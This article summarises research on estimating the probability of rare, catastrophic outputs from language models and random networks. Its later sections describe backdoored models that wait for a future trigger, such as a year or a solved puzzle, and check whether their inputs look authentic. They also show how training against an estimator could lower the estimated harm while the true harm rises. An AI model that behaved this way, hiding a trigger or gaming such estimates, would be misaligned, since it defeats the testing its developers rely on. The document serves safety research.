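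The main activation-based method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a single direction chosen for its importance to the target. It then pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The method uses sorting to avoid checking them one by one.

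For example, suppose the target wins only if both parts take extreme values, and each does so independently for one input in 10,000. Both are extreme for one input in 100 million, so the recorded inputs almost certainly include no such case. But they include about seven extreme values of each part. Pairing every recorded value of one part with every recorded value of the other gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, and both parts are extreme in between 40 and 50 of them. This gives the correct probability of about one in 100 million. The calculation relies on the presumption of independence, because two uncorrelated parts can still have a shared cause.

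The table gives the typical factor by which each method's estimates were wrong, calculated from the study's average squared errors on a log scale:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the target's lead over other tokens | 11 | 12 | 12 |
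| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version did better than the other on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Fitting a normal distribution was barely better than a fixed guess, as the single-neuron example would suggest. Quadratic logit decomposition became more accurate with more inputs but levelled off below importance sampling's accuracy, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

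They remain interested in activation-based methods because some rare outputs are too hard to search for. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256-bit outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a more sensible estimate of about 10⁻⁷⁷. This example is artificial, though, and the experiment did not include anything like it.

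### What an estimate of zero should cost

Importance sampling returns zero if its search finds no input that produces the target. Two of the measures from the first section, the Itakura–Saito loss and squared error on a log scale, are then infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c to fit the known probabilities of other target tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

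The loss that they propose instead adds up a price over every probability t between the truth and the estimate. The price is the distance from t to the truth, multiplied by

1 / (t + ε)^α

Here ε is a tiny constant, and a larger α puts a larger penalty on small values of t. An underestimate covers smaller values of t than an overestimate does, so raising α increases the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. If ε is negligible and the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the penalty for underestimating is the same as for overestimating at α = 1.5, 4.8 times as large at α = 2, and 100 times as large at α = 3. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

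A company could set α from its own losses. In the first section's rebuild example, the loss from one mistake is 24 times the loss from the other, so α = 2 would be about right.

The constant ε determines how heavily the loss penalises an estimate of zero. If the true probability is one in a million, and ε has the value that Parulekar and Liu use at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 1,100, while an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten gives a loss of about 3. The score of a method that often returns zero therefore depends mostly on those zeros. When the researchers increased ε, the losses of the importance-sampling methods fell steeply, while the comparison between the activation-based methods hardly changed.

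### Searching among activations

Parulekar and Liu also propose avoiding estimates of zero by applying multilevel splitting to activations just before the model's final output, so the search doesn't have to find a text. Their method scores each of 2,000 sets of activations by how far the target token is from being the model's top choice, and keeps the closest 40% in each round. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 rounds.

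The researchers fitted the distribution of the small random changes between rounds to real activations, and the estimates depend strongly on the shape of its tail. They tested tails of different weights on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the hardest kind. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the heavier tail that they usually use, one estimate was that low, and with a still heavier tail, none were.

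They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and inputs, without adjusting the estimates afterwards. The table shows the average loss for the models with one, two and four layers:

| Method | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting among activations | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
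| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Splitting does best if overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, although quadratic logit decomposition nearly matches it on the two-layer model. Splitting's estimates are centred close to the truth, but a few are far too low. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, so it does better when underestimates are worse than overestimates. It also takes about a second per target, compared with several minutes for splitting.

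Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's study but last in this one. This study also fixed an error in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, but the reversal is probably due mostly to how the two studies treated zeros. A company that had true probabilities for similar events could adjust its estimates as Wu and Hilton did, and importance sampling might still be its best method.

The advantage of splitting is also less certain than it appears in the table. For an outcome with a probability of one in a billion, the "true" value is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat quadratic logit decomposition on every model at α = 1.5, though it remained ahead when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets.

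### Networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends Gaussian propagation by also tracking higher-order cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances. The third measures how lopsided a distribution is, which a normal approximation ignores, as it did for the single neuron above.

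The test of rare events used a network with 256 neurons per layer, random weights and normally distributed inputs. The event was an output neuron's value exceeding 3. The method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,700 inputs. With that budget, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

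The method's advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. When Wu and colleagues used it to estimate average outputs, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but their current code spends most of its running time on steps that this count hardly includes.

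The larger limitation is that the guarantees cover only networks with random weights. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions, so the presumption of independence is nearly true, but training makes the contributions related. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network as partly structured and partly random, and expect that finding the structure may require a record of the training process.

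Hilton describes a more ambitious conjecture, that reasoning from a quantity's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. The method may need someone to point out that structure, such as a hidden trigger. If the conjecture is true, the approach would apply far more generally, but nobody has proved it or shown that it holds for realistic language models.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

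If an estimate of a failure's probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can train the model to lower that estimate. Wu and Hilton explain how this generalises adversarial training. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Developers could use an activation-based estimate to reduce the probability of a failure they had never seen.

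Wu and colleagues tested the basic idea on a harmless task. They trained a small network to imitate a random one by reducing an estimate of its average error, without running any sample inputs through either network. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has no guarantees for partly trained networks.

Training against an estimate also gives the optimiser a new proxy to exploit. Suppose harm requires two features to be active at once, and the estimator multiplies their separate rates. Training could change the model in a way that lowers the estimate while making the harm more common:

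| | Each feature active | Estimated chance of harm | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (features independent) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| After training (features always active together) | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |

The estimate has fallen to a quarter of its original value, but the true probability has risen fiftyfold. The estimator ignores how the features are related, so training to lower its estimate would not discourage this change. It is unknown whether real training would produce such changes, since the network that Wu and colleagues trained had no rare harm to avoid.

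Picking the finished model with the lowest estimate has a similar effect. Suppose 16 models are equally dangerous, and their estimates have independent normal errors on a log scale. Quadratic logit decomposition had a typical error of about a factor of nine on the larger models. With errors of that size, the lowest of the 16 estimates will typically be about 50 times too low. A second estimate that wasn't used in training or selection would help, as long as it didn't rely on the first method's independence assumption.

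### The inputs that the estimate covers

An estimate applies only to the distribution of inputs chosen for it. For the model that waits for 2032, Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers cannot get right, such as the name of the president. If ten independent details each have a one-in-100 chance of looking right, a random article has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of convincing the model. Sampling would almost certainly never produce such an article, but a method that found the ten checks inside the network could still give a probability above zero.

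That number would be useful as a warning that the network contains such a mechanism, but not as a forecast of the risk, because when 2032 arrives, real articles will have every detail right and the model will fail every time. Developers could respond to the warning by comparing or retraining models until it disappeared.

The Alignment Research Center considers widening the distribution with random noise. In the extreme case, the distribution would be uniform over all possible inputs and so include every catastrophic one. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular 1,000-token input would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰, and failures on meaningless text could easily account for almost all of the estimate.

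A model might also wait for an input that only it predicts, such as the solution to a puzzle that it predicts people will eventually solve. Red teams who did not know the solution could not put it in their tests. The center hopes to use any information the model has about future inputs, but has no method for doing this.

### Limits on computation

Even for a fixed distribution of inputs, no efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network. Estimating such averages accurately is at least NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. For example, a model could act catastrophically only if its input satisfies a particular logical formula, and deciding whether any such input exists can be infeasible.

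A reasonable guess may still be possible. Suppose there are N possible inputs, and half of all formulas of some kind have exactly one solution while the rest have none. If nobody can tell whether a given formula has a solution, 1/(2N) is a sensible estimate of the chance that a random input satisfies it. This is the average chance across these formulas, although the true chance for any one of them is either 1/N or zero.

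Methods that assign a probability distribution to a network's activations face a further difficulty. If the distribution includes only activations that some input could produce, the estimate is exactly right for some distribution of inputs. The estimate can then be above zero only if a catastrophic input exists, and it may be infeasible to determine whether one does. If the distribution also includes impossible activations, the estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own calculations, because the distribution may include activations in which the checks fail, even though they never do. The center suggests tracking summary statistics that need not match any actual distribution.

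It also argues that estimates need only be good enough to detect deliberate harm. If training has made a model dangerous, the information that made it dangerous came from training. An estimator that started from the model's random initial weights and received the same information as the model throughout training might stay accurate enough to detect this. This is a plausible research goal, but the center has not shown that such an estimator exists for any trained model.

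### From one token to a whole task

The language-model experiments concern a model's most likely next token after a short string of random tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because developers could simply block any token they were worried about. Harmful behaviour is more likely to involve long outputs and a series of actions. They suggest that a formal test could define such an event, for example by using another language model to check whether the output contains faulty code. Estimating the event's probability would then require tracking the distribution through both models.

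An agent also uses each token it chooses as input for the next step. If two tokens are plausible at each of 1,000 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, each with its own activations. Parulekar and Liu mention two methods from 2026 that estimate rare events over whole replies, but both rely on generating text, so they may miss failures that are hard to produce.

When asked about complex, interactive failures, Hilton said that the approach would have to cover long sampled outputs and any programs the model runs, such as Python code. He agreed that this sounds "scarily ambitious". In the database example, the agent's next action depends on what the server returns, which no analysis of the agent's weights can reveal. Even a perfect method would give only the agent's policy, so the company would still need its own records for the other factors in the probability of harm.
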